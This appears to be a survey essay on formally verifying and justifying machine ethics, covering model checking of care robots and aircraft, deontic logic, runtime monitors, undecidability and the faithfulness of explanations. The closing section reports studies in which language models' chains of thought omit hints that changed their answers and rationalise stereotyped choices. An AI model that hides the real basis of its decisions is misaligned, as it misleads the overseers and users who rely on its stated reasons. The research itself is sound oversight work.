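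Approval is still useful, because engineers should not choose a household's values for it and readable rules let people catch some mistakes. But people can approve the values without knowing what the encoded rules imply. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that even a fairly simple care robot had a principle that divided its options into 13 regions, each a different combination of ethical features. Few patients could work out what such a principle would mean for them. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues also ask who counts as a stakeholder, who is left out, and when society's values should override those of the people consulted. For example, a guest asleep in the smart home has as much reason as the owner to care about the fire, but is unlikely to have approved the rules.

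### Checking the reasoning and checking the rules

Dennis and Fisher identify two classes of property that engineers could prove if approval is not enough. The first is that the program implements its ethical reasoning correctly, which often means always choosing the least unethical option according to its theory. The proofs about ETHAN's plan ordering and the Asimov governor are of this kind. Such a proof would not have exposed the problem with the smart home, because the program was applying its version of double effect correctly when it ruled out the evacuation.

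The second class concerns whether the engineers chose the right rules. People first agree on what the machine should do in a particular scenario, and the model checker then determines whether the rules always make it do that. For the smart home, the property was that the system evacuates whenever there is a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening. A resident can agree to that without knowing about the doctrine of double effect.

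Dennis and Fisher's emergency-landing scenario works in the same way. The policy ranks four general concerns, from most to least serious: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Landing in the field with people in it violates the concern about people. Landing on the road or under the power lines violates the concern about property, and landing in the empty field violates none of the concerns. The earlier check confirmed the agreed behaviour, which is to use the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

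This begins to address validation because the expected answer does not come from the policy. A pilot can say that an empty field is better than a road without knowing how the software ranks them, so the check compares the policy with a separate judgement. It can also reveal errors that a proof of the first class would miss, such as a ranking entered backwards, as in the brake-failure listing. If harming people were ranked as the least serious concern, a check that the aircraft lands among people only as a last resort would fail, because the aircraft would land among them rather than on the road.

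The choice of scenario properties matters, though. The property about the road would still hold under the reversed ranking, because the empty field violates no concern and so comes first under any ranking. The four concerns also produce a tie that may be unintended. The road and the power lines both violate only the concern about property, so the policy treats them as equally bad, although a pilot would probably have a firm preference. The more detailed policy in the group's earlier work separated them by treating objects on the ground as a further concern. A scenario check would reveal the tie only if somebody included a property that tested for it.

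The check covers every combination within a scenario, but people still have to think of the scenarios, as they do in testing. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one given by proofs of the first class.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

Scenario checks need an agreed answer, but people disagree about some cases. The best-known are the trolley problems, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced. In the most famous, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Small changes in the description of such a case can change people's views considerably.

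Disagreement also arises in quite ordinary settings. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, imagine a home shortly before Christmas. The mother has presents to wrap, and a video game would keep her child quiet, although the model treats playing it as bad for the child. Three ethical theories lead to three different actions:

- The utilitarian system turns on the game and leaves the mother to watch her favourite show, which has a higher utility than wrapping presents.
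- The Kantian system may not use anyone merely as a means, so it turns on the game and also reminds her about the presents, which will benefit the child.
- The double-effect system does nothing, because the other two options use something bad for the child to achieve something good.

Engineers could prove that each system follows its own theory perfectly, but the proofs would not help a parent choose between the systems. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could run several theories at once, and hesitate or ask a person when the theories conflict. This would suit the Christmas presents case better than the fire, where there may be no time to wait.

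Some faults in a machine's rules can be found without agreeing on what the machine should do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes automated checks for conflicting rules, which no machine could always obey together, and for redundant rules, which a machine already obeys by obeying another. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must protect a patient's privacy while dressing her, but she is claustrophobic and insists on open curtains. The robot's rules need to cover this case, whatever one thinks it should do.

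Feng and colleagues ran such checks on 233 rules in nine case studies, including care robots and drones that detect tree disease. Teams of ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers took part, and the checks found 62 problems. This shows that rules can contain mistakes even when people with the relevant expertise help to write them. It does not show that a quarter of the rules were morally wrong, since one problem can involve several rules and a redundant rule may do no harm. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a version of the tool that checks for five kinds of problem and highlights the cause of each. Two of the five, rules that permit too much and rules that forbid too much, require moral input, because somebody must first say which behaviour is undesirable and which is worth protecting.

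Dennis's later slides, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, list another property of this sort, freedom from fanaticism. Fanaticism can arise when a machine combines several moral theories because nobody is sure which is right. It means that a theory held with very little confidence determines the decision, usually because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a person has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves more people on average. It has 1% confidence in a theory that treats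 rescuing someone in plain danger as an absolute duty. That theory scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000.

A common method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each score by the robot's confidence in the theory and adds the results:

- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, although it has 99% confidence in a theory that favours going left. With these scores, the theory of absolute duty would determine the choice unless the robot's confidence in it fell below about 1 in 9,000.

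Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism without saying which room is correct. A method is fanatical at a given level, say 5%, if, for any set of theories and actions, one can add theories that together hold at most 5% of the confidence and determine the ranking of the actions, even when all the other theories rank them differently. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. If the method first discards the most extreme scores, up to 5% of the confidence at each end, it is fanatical only at levels above 5%. A third method, which ranks actions by their confidence-weighted median score, is never fanatical. In the example, the medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left.

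The median also has a drawback, because a robot with more than 50% confidence in one theory ignores all the others, however wrong an action would be under them. Szabo and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise that discards a moderate share of the extreme scores. Freedom from fanaticism is also not morally neutral. Someone who believes in an absolute duty to rescue the person in plain sight may think a huge penalty for walking away is right. Engineers can prove that a robot is free from fanaticism without settling which room it should enter, but people still have to agree that they want this property.

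### When the rules change with the situation

A fixed set of rules can be wrong in a new setting. Dennis and colleagues note that moving an aircraft ten metres to the left might endanger people when it is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. They therefore gave each phase of flight its own ranked list of concerns.

Juno handles such changes with a default set of values and a list of exceptions. Each exception has a condition, called a guard, and the changes to make when the guard is true. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues give the example of a system that saves electricity. Switching off a light is always worth +1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the light would total 1 − 10 = −9, so the system leaves it on. It switches the light off at night, when the total is +1, and also during the day,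 because people can see without it.

At each step, Juno gathers information, works out which guards are true, applies their changes to the default values, and then decides what to do. It starts from the defaults each time, so changes made for last night's conditions do not carry over into the morning. Two exceptions that can apply together must not give the same thing different values, because the result would then depend on which one the program applied first.

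Users may want to edit these rules, for instance if they change their minds about screen time. They can find out by trial and error whether they like a new rule about video games, but not whether the house will evacuate in a fire. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the model checker switch the guards on and off in every possible order and combination, and proved:

□(B fire → ♦D evacuate)

The diamond means "eventually", and D means that the agent has attempted the action. So whenever the system believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. If a user's edit broke this property, the counterexample would help the user correct the edit.

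The property is weaker than it may look. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a system that waited an hour would satisfy it. The dressing robot's ten-minute rule is stricter about timing. The property also requires only an attempt at evacuation, which may not get anyone out. The proof covered Juno's utilitarian and Kantian agents, but not the double-effect agent, which would not evacuate. Even the Kantian result probably depends partly on utilitarian reasoning, because the Kantian rule only forbids actions. On an ordinary evening with quiet children, it would allow an evacuation as readily as turning on the lights, so the researchers had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions it allowed.

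Dennis and Fisher suggest that a machine could also learn its users' priorities over time, store them as explicit rules, and recheck itself against standard scenarios after each change. It would alert someone if the new preferences conflicted with standard ethics. The check could be automatic, but people would first have to agree on the scenarios. According to Dennis's later slides, machine ethics has few standard examples and no widely accepted benchmarks.

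## Can a machine that learned its ethics be verified by proof?

Engineers could prove things about ETHAN, the consequence engine and the smart home because all three run on rules that people wrote and can read. In this field, proofs typically concern rules of this kind. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews ethical machines whose builders also evaluated them. It gives the consequence engine as its example of model checking, but describes an ethical Turing test for Anderson and Anderson's program, which learned its principles from an ethicist's verdicts.

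To prove that a machine never harms anyone, engineers need a precise rule and a definition of "harm" that refers to something in the machine. ETHAN has both, because its policy includes a concern about hitting people and a label on each plan shows whether the plan risks it. A neural network has neither, only a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs scored well. Some pattern among those numbers may correspond to injury, and interpretability researchers look for such patterns, but engineers cannot simply identify them and put them in a formula.

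Charisi and colleagues conclude that engineers need a symbolic representation of what a machine has learned before they can formally verify the machine in this way. Dennis and Fisher think that formal verification of purely bottom-up machines may be beyond current methods, though testing is still possible. Symbolic systems are often easier to verify, but learned ones usually cope better with large problems, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from an international workshop.

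Engineers could also judge only the network's outputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. A model M passes if J(i, M(i)) is true for every input i. This avoids having to find "harm" inside the network, but it requires someone to write J. For a chatbot, J would have to determine whether any possible reply to any possible message was manipulative, cruel or dangerous, and nobody knows how to write such a function.

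Researchers have several ways round these problems, each with a narrower guarantee than the proofs about ETHAN.

### Turning what was learned into rules

Some machines learn rules in readable form. GenEth, for instance, stores its principles as logical conditions. Dennis and Fisher note that existing verification methods work on explicit rules whether people wrote them or a machine learned them. Engineers could check, for example, that a learned principle never ranks each of two actions above the other. Such checks could not show that the ethicist's examples covered enough kinds of case.

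A neural network would have to be translated into rules before it could be verified by proof, and the translation may lose something. Charisi and colleagues point out that a complex system may weigh a million features separately, while an explanation short enough for people to read will list only the most important few.

Suppose engineers extract twenty rules from a network that decides when a care robot should call a doctor, and the rules agree with the network in 99% of test cases. They then prove that the rules never leave a patient in danger without help. The network might still leave a patient in danger in the other 1% of cases, and the proof would not help anyone find them. If the rules worked well enough, the engineers could avoid this problem by running them instead of the network.

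### Proving numerical properties

Engineers can prove numerical properties of the network itself. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely it is that an image shows a cat. Its raw output could be above 1 or below 0, which makes no sense as a probability. If its designers add a final step that forces every output to be between 0 and 1, they can guarantee that range for every possible image, but they can't guarantee that the network recognises cats.

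A more useful property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input x₀ do not change the network's answer:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, label(x) = label(x₀)

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change considered. The workshop report describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Researchers verified the neural networks that label parts of its sonar images, along with aspects of the whole control system. For such a vehicle, robustness would mean that a little extra noise could not make a network label a pipe as seabed. But a network can be robust and still wrong, for example if it labels a diver as debris however the noise varies.

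In principle, engineers could check a network of fixed size by trying every input. Melo and colleagues note that an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, or about 10²³⁶. They suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checking the regions instead. This is more practical, but it still requires J.

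Some moral requirements are easy to put into numbers. For example, a bank could require that changing only an applicant's recorded sex never changes the network's loan decision. This requirement is precise enough to check, but a network could meet it and still disadvantage women by relying on occupation or working hours, so people would have to decide whether this was the kind of fairness they wanted.

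### Obligations over time

Several recent projects state such requirements in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Oφ means that φ is obligatory, Pφ that it is permitted and Fφ that it is forbidden. Forbidding φ is the same as requiring its negation, so Fφ ≡ O¬φ. Deontic temporal logic adds symbols for time, such as G for "always".

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies this logic to a project that studies mental health through people's financial data. The researchers drew ethical issues from their institution's ethics review, a data-protection assessment, earlier research and the EU AI Act. They then expressed the resulting duties in deontic temporal logic and turned them into constraints for verification. A rule for such a project might be:

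G(consent_withdrawn → O¬use_data)

This means that whenever a participant has withdrawn consent, the project must not use her data. The O is useful because it separates what ought to happen from what does happen. If the project uses the data anyway, the duty still exists, and another rule can state what the project now owes her, such as an apology and deletion. In ordinary temporal logic, a rule that the project never uses the data would then be false.

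Drechsler and Plump describe two other examples. Priya and Rao (2025) used deontic temporal logic and automated theorem proving to evaluate fairness and other properties of a loan-prediction system and of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The properties they evaluated concern each system as a whole, so nobody has to interpret its internal calculations. Ghosh and Smith (2026) built and checked a simplified model of an unmanned aircraft in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Their results apply to a real aircraft only as far as it matches the model. The logic is still developing. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines time and obligation with a logic of what agents "see to" by their choices.

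*Mechanical Conscience* points out that deontic logic gives verdicts such as "permitted" or "forbidden", whereas a robot's controller continuously adjusts quantities such as speed and force. It proposes turning each rule into a degree of compliance that the controller can use. Somebody then has to decide how much compliance is enough, for example when a robot is gripping a patient's arm.

### A verified governor around a learned component

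Dennis and Fisher describe planning and learning methods as inherently hard to verify. Engineers can leave the learned component unverified and instead verify the part of the system that checks its output before the machine acts. ETHAN already does this with its planner, since its proofs cover only how plans are ranked. In principle, a language model could propose the plans instead.

Melo and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which the system runs J on every output of the network. If J accepts the output, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system substitutes a stock output that J is known to accept. The proof takes one line, because J accepts the final output in either case. The proof holds however badly the network behaves, as long as the network and J always finish running.

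But this arrangement requires an acceptable stock output for every input. A chatbot can often refuse to answer, but when an aircraft's brakes have failed, every choice risks some harm. We also don't always know how to write J. For example, soldiers may not cause harm disproportionate to their military objective, and Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, says that no known ethical governor could assess whether a response is proportionate.

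The governor also needs an accurate description of each option. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that can either use misleading emotional pressure to steer a user or present the facts and leave the decision to her. Their program chooses the second option if its input marks the first as manipulative. Without that label, it can reason correctly and still choose manipulation. A program that spots manipulation in ordinary conversation would probably have to be a trained network too. The designers' proof about the decision would then depend on an unverified network's description of the options.

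### Checking the rules while the machine runs

A proof made before a machine is used may no longer apply once the machine has learned something new. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that learning may lead an agent to new goals and plans, and that repeating a full check each time may be difficult or impossible. Costantini therefore proposes runtime verification, in which software compares the machine's behaviour with formal rules while the machine is running.

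In Costantini's system, a designer specifies which events trigger a check, what property should then hold and for how long, which later events would make the check irrelevant, and what to do if the property fails. For Nao, the trigger could be a patient refusing a tablet. The property could be that the robot does not email the doctor for an hour, and the check would no longer apply if the patient fell. If the robot emailed too early, the system could tell the patient and switch to a different version of the reminder software.

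The workshop report describes a trial of runtime verification on a robot designed to grasp debris in space. Researchers wrote 20 requirements, such as where the arm should touch an object, how much force it should apply and how it should avoid collisions. They checked the system before and during operation, in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. However, some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. These were safety requirements, but a monitor would check an ethical rule in the same way if someone could write it in terms of events the monitor can detect.

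Monitoring covers only what actually happens, so it may detect a fault too late. A monitor that measures the force on a patient's arm can stop the robot from pressing harder, but it cannot undo a bruise. Monitors also cannot catch breaches of some rules that a model checker can handle. For example, a monitor could never report a breach of the smart home's rule about "eventually" attempting an evacuation, because the home might still attempt one later. The rule would need a deadline, as in Drechsler and Plump's example of a rule that assistance must follow within one or two steps of detecting a threat to life.

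### Formal checks during training

Formal rules can also shape what a machine learns. Costantini describes the "restraining bolt", a method named after a device in *Star Wars* that restricts a droid's behaviour. It makes a machine that learns from rewards also obey rules written in temporal logic. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds deontic constraints to the same kind of learning.

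Formal Raising, which Drechsler and Plump proposed in 2026, would extend formal checks to the whole development of a language model. It builds on "model raising", Aydin and colleagues' proposal to introduce values from the start of training instead of correcting a model's behaviour after it has acquired abilities. Both proposals resemble Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that researchers build a child-like machine and educate it.

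In Formal Raising, a program ranks possible actions by the ethical properties they violate. Developers can turn the rankings into training examples, pairs of better and worse answers, or increasingly difficult exercises. If actions tie, a human teacher can add an example or a new property to settle similar cases.

So far, Drechsler and Plump have written a small C program and applied it to a few invented scenarios. The program shows that the ranking works on simple descriptions of actions. They have not trained a model on the program's verdicts, so there is no evidence yet that doing so would make a model behave better.

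Even if the training worked, the guarantee would not cover the trained model. Drechsler and Plump criticise ordinary training because it can make bad behaviour unlikely without ruling it out. A network trained on formally checked examples would have the same weakness, because the check covers only the examples, not the network's responses to new situations. To rule out an action, the checker would have to keep running after training and block the action, which would make it a governor. Drechsler and Plump also suggest using the checker after training in this way.

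They accept that verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques. Instead, they recommend specifying the points where a model connects to other software, such as its use of tools and memory. One of their rules is that dangerous actions always require authorisation. Engineers can enforce this when the model requests such an action, without knowing why it did so.

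The demonstration also uses a questionable ranking. Non-discrimination is a strict rule that overrides everything else, whereas protection of life is only the highest-ranked of the ordinary properties. If one action saves a life by using a discriminatory criterion and the other lets the person die without discriminating, the program selects the second. Drechsler and Plump present their ranking as an illustration, and some people might defend this result in some cases. But if developers used such a ranking to generate training data, every example could be formally correct and still teach the model something the developers didn't intend.

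### What proofs cost

Nallur reports that verifying four properties of the unmanned aircraft took four days, citing the group's 2016 article, whose abstract gives no times. In their earlier conference paper, Dennis and colleagues proved four properties in less than two minutes altogether. Both figures could be right if the later model was larger. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and twelve doublings would turn a minute and a half into about four days. Still, the four-day figure is a poor guide to how long such proofs generally take.

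More broadly, Nallur worries that model checkers cannot keep up in real time when a machine's surroundings and policies change. Engineers can partly avoid this by checking possible changes in advance, as the smart home's designers did. Runtime monitors also need much less computation than model checkers. Costantini cites experiments with one type of monitor in which the computation usually grew only in proportion to the number of events.

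Verification also takes people's time. Costantini notes that engineers often have to rewrite an agent in a language that the model checker accepts. Specialists usually do some of this work by hand and may introduce mistakes. Theorem proving often needs human help too.

AI is reducing the work this takes, because it can now write proofs that a separate program checks step by step. A regulator doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, since the checker will reject an invalid step. This makes an old proposal more realistic. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) recommended requiring the makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

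But someone still has to supply the specification. If it defines harm only as falls, an AI might quickly prove that a care robot never harms its patient, and the proof would be valid even if the robot bruised her every morning. Drechsler and Plump suggest that language models could translate policy documents into formal properties, which tools would check for contradictions and experts would approve. This could save a lot of drafting. However, experts also wrote the smart home's rules and did not notice that those rules forbade an evacuation. Costantini quotes a similar judgement that specifying what to monitor is the "biggest bottleneck" to using runtime verification successfully.

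### The argument from the halting problem

Some researchers argue that no amount of time or skill would be enough to verify moral behaviour in general. They base this argument on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem for every program and input.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler apply this to a railway. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a switch. The software might be sound, or it might send a train towards workers on the track when it receives some sequence of signals. A robot has the complete code and must detain her if the software is malicious and release her otherwise. Although nothing is hidden or random and there is a right answer, no robot can find it in every case.

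The proof turns any instance of the halting problem into a question about whether switch software is safe. For any program B and input y, one can write switch software that, on receiving a signal n characters long, runs B on y for n steps. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it keeps the train on the safe track. So some signal will endanger the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether switch software was safe could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

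Melo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI models with a different construction. If a verifier could tell whether any given model always satisfies J, someone could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The verifier would be wrong about this model in either case, because the model produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it and always satisfies J if the verifier rejects it.

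These arguments are sound, but they concern a verifier that must handle every possible program. Englert and colleagues concede that the cases it gets wrong may be rare. They also worry that governments could use the theorem to excuse war crimes by autonomous weapons as mathematically unavoidable.

Melo and colleagues reply that engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can start with components they have proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. The railway could likewise refuse to install any switch software that comes without a proof of safety. It would sometimes reject safe software whose author could not supply a proof, but it would not have to solve the halting problem.

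Melo and colleagues also recommend systems that are certain to stop. A neural network of fixed size always stops, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each output. A language model produces its answer piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers impose a maximum length. If they run the model repeatedly as an agent, they need another limit on the whole process.

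The title of the later journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates what stopping can achieve. The switch software in Englert and colleagues' proof always stops quickly, but its safety is still undecidable in general because the signal can be any length. Engineers must also limit the input. A fixed cap on the total number of steps does this, because the program can read only a limited amount before it stops. The number of cases is then finite, though it may be far too large to check.

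Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such a check covers only one fixed system. If the system can rewrite itself, the result may not apply to its next version, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would also need verifying.

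This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single certificate to cover a machine that can change itself without limit. Engineers can still check each new version before release, or allow only changes that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. They would indeed make the machine learn less freely, but that may be acceptable for a robot that gives people their medicine.

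## Can a machine show that it is ethical by justifying its decisions?

In the cases Slavkovik describes, where two agents could reasonably choose differently, there may be no agreed answer to check a machine against. People can still ask for the machine's reasons and consider whether those reasons would satisfy the people it affects.

We often judge each other by how we justify our decisions. Suppose a dying patient asks her doctor not to tell her brother about her illness, and the doctor agrees. The doctor cannot prove that this was right, but can explain that the patient was competent, that she asked for privacy, and that her brother was in no danger. The brother may still object, but he now knows what the doctor considered and can point to anything the doctor missed. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe Moor's full ethical agents as able to justify their judgements.

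Reasons also help us predict what a machine will do next. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) warn that a model could make acceptable decisions through flawed reasoning and then make bad ones in new situations. A care robot that accepts a patient's refusal because she is competent will probably accept her next one, but a robot that accepts it only because its battery is low may not.

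### Three things people may be asking for

People who ask whether a machine can justify a decision may want to know whether a good justification exists, whether the machine can state it, or whether it was the reason the machine acted. Suppose the patient who refused her tablet at eleven really was in danger by three, when the robot emailed her doctor. Three robots that differ in whether they can state that justification, or whether they acted on it, could all have sent the same email.

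| Robot | Does a good reason exist? | Can the robot state it? | Did the robot act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an email after four hours | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the same timer, but a language model writes an explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calculates the patient's risk and reports the calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A patient who complains about this email may care only whether there was a good reason to send it. A regulator also needs to know whether the robot acted on that reason, because the timer will also trigger an email after four hours for the next patient, whether or not she is in danger.

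Here, a machine acted on a reason if that reason helped produce its decision. An explanation is faithful if it reports the reasons the machine acted on. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the decision was good.

### Rules and rejected alternatives

A logic-based system can justify a decision with the reasoning that produced it. ETHAN, the aircraft's emergency planner, could explain its choices using the same comparison of plans that Dennis and Fisher verified. After the brake failure, the aircraft could report that it turned left because the other routes endangered a person or a manned aircraft, and its policy ranks those dangers as worse than damage to itself or the runway lights.

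This explanation is faithful because the machine used the same comparison to select the plan. It also gives people something specific to dispute. An airport manager could object to the ranking or point out that there were lights on the right as well.

### Arguments and counterarguments

A machine that receives conflicting information has to justify what it believed as well as what it did. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an "adjudicator" that receives incompatible reports from other machines, weighs the arguments based on them, and gives people a recommendation with a justification.

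A simple way to weigh arguments comes from OSCAR, a program by the philosopher John Pollock. Each statement has a strength from 0 to 1, where 1 means certain. An argument can defeat a less certain statement if it relies only on stronger ones. Suppose a care robot has two reports:

- The tablet is missing from the tray, so the patient probably took it (strength 0.6).
- A camera shows the tablet in the bin, so she did not take it (strength 0.9).

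The second argument defeats the first, and the robot recommends calling the doctor. It then receives a report, with strength 0.95, that the camera's picture is from yesterday. This defeats the camera argument, so the robot again concludes that she probably took the tablet, and it withdraws its recommendation. The robot can justify its decision by listing all three reports and explaining why each argument succeeded or failed.

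Bringsjord and colleagues think OSCAR does not examine its uncertain arguments closely enough. They want every step, including uncertain ones such as reasoning by analogy, to follow a stated pattern that a program can check. A doctor could then be sure that the recommendation followed from the reports and the chosen ethical principles. The check would not show that the reports were true or the principles right.

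### Do the reasons make sense together?

Some philosophers think we can test the reasons for an action without first agreeing on the right answer. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim build on the tradition of Immanuel Kant and write each action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They then ask whether the agent could rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it.

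For example, a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone who could get away with stealing a watch did so, the shop would lock the watches away and he could no longer get away with it. His plan fails the test because one of his own reasons would stop being true. Hooker and Kim write the requirement as:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

C(a) means the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means a performs the action. The last part means that everyone the reasons apply to does the same. P means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond here means "the agent can rationally believe that".

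People could try to pass this test by describing their reasons very narrowly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss on time. Few ambulance drivers are in exactly that position, so the siren would still work if they all did the same. But if he would also use it to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he needs to be somewhere on time, and the city would crack down if every driver used the siren for that. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning.

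A second test concerns autonomy, which Hooker and Kim define as not interfering with other people's coherent plans. They apply it to a patient who refuses a tablet that would make her more comfortable. In their account of Anderson and Anderson's method, notifying the overseer scores +1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, and staying silent scores −1 and +2, so the machine should stay silent. They reply that a notification does not by itself stop the patient from doing anything. If it would make her lose privileges that she plans to use, the machine should notify the overseer only if she gave informed consent to that arrangement.

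This reasoning is clear, but it depends on a narrow definition of autonomy. Many patients would feel overridden by a robot that reported a private medical choice, even if they lost no privileges. A coherent justification may therefore fail to satisfy the person it is meant for.

The tests can also be insensitive to risk. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) consider a car that must brake to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, since he would be killed or badly hurt. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might avoid a crash, "even if this is improbable". The car must therefore brake, and the same reasoning would require it to brake even if a fatal crash behind it were 99% likely.

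In both papers, the reasons tested are those of the machine's programmer. Hooker and Kim suggest that the machine can explain an action by citing the plan behind the rule it followed, but people still have to identify that plan. A company could programme a robot to report refusals because this reduces the company's insurance costs, but write down a plan about patient safety, and the tests would assess the written plan. Kim and colleagues also note that their approach requires the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to be rule-based, which rules out a language model deciding on its own.

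### Reasons before and after the answer

Language models can easily produce reasons, either in a chain of thought written before the answer or in an explanation written after it. Suppose a driverless car must hit either one doctor or five criminals. A model that reasons first might write that all lives have equal value and that five outweigh one, and then choose to save the five. A model that answers first might choose to save the doctor and then explain that doctors save other people's lives.

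Both explanations sound sensible, but the second cannot have influenced the choice, because the model wrote it afterwards. It might still describe what led the model to choose the doctor, though we cannot tell from the text alone.

Samway and colleagues studied this difference using 640 dilemmas about a car with failed brakes. They varied the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people at risk, and put between one and five people in each group. They asked many models to choose whom to save. Some prompts requested the reasoning before the decision, and others requested the decision first. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist (about outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and eight were deontological (about duties or rules, such as treating everyone equally).

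The balance of reasons could range from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). A second score measured how much the models favored saving the larger group when the groups differed in size.

| Average across models | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Balance of reasons, age dilemmas | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Balance of reasons, gender dilemmas | −0.143 | −0.003 |
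| Saving the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

About 53% of the reasons were consequentialist when the models reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62% when they decided first. According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, but the overall average is slightly consequentialist. The difference between the two orders is better supported than the claim about which theory the models favour.

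The models that reasoned before deciding gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often. This may be because a concern for equality can also favour the larger group, since it stops a model from counting a doctor's life as worth more than a criminal's. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first may rely on learned associations about different kinds of people, and then defend the choice with consequentialist reasons.

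They also found that reasons given before a decision correlated more strongly with how often models saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards did. This suggests that chains of thought are more faithful than later explanations, although the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. The order of the prompt changed the decisions as well as the reasons, and saving one doctor over five criminals needs a different defence from saving the criminals. The change in reasons therefore does not prove that the later explanations were false.

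### Are chains of thought faithful?

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by giving a model a hint and checking whether its chain of thought mentions it. If the hint changes the answer but goes unmentioned, the chain of thought omits something that affected the decision. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known studies of this kind.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, models gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other details from the question. A hiring system that did this could reject a woman because of her sex and plausibly cite her experience as the reason.

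In the second, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, but the results show that training a model to write out longer reasoning does not guarantee that it writes out all of its reasoning.

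Researchers can also alter the written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer whatever the text contains, the answer probably did not depend on the text. They found that this dependence varied widely between tasks.

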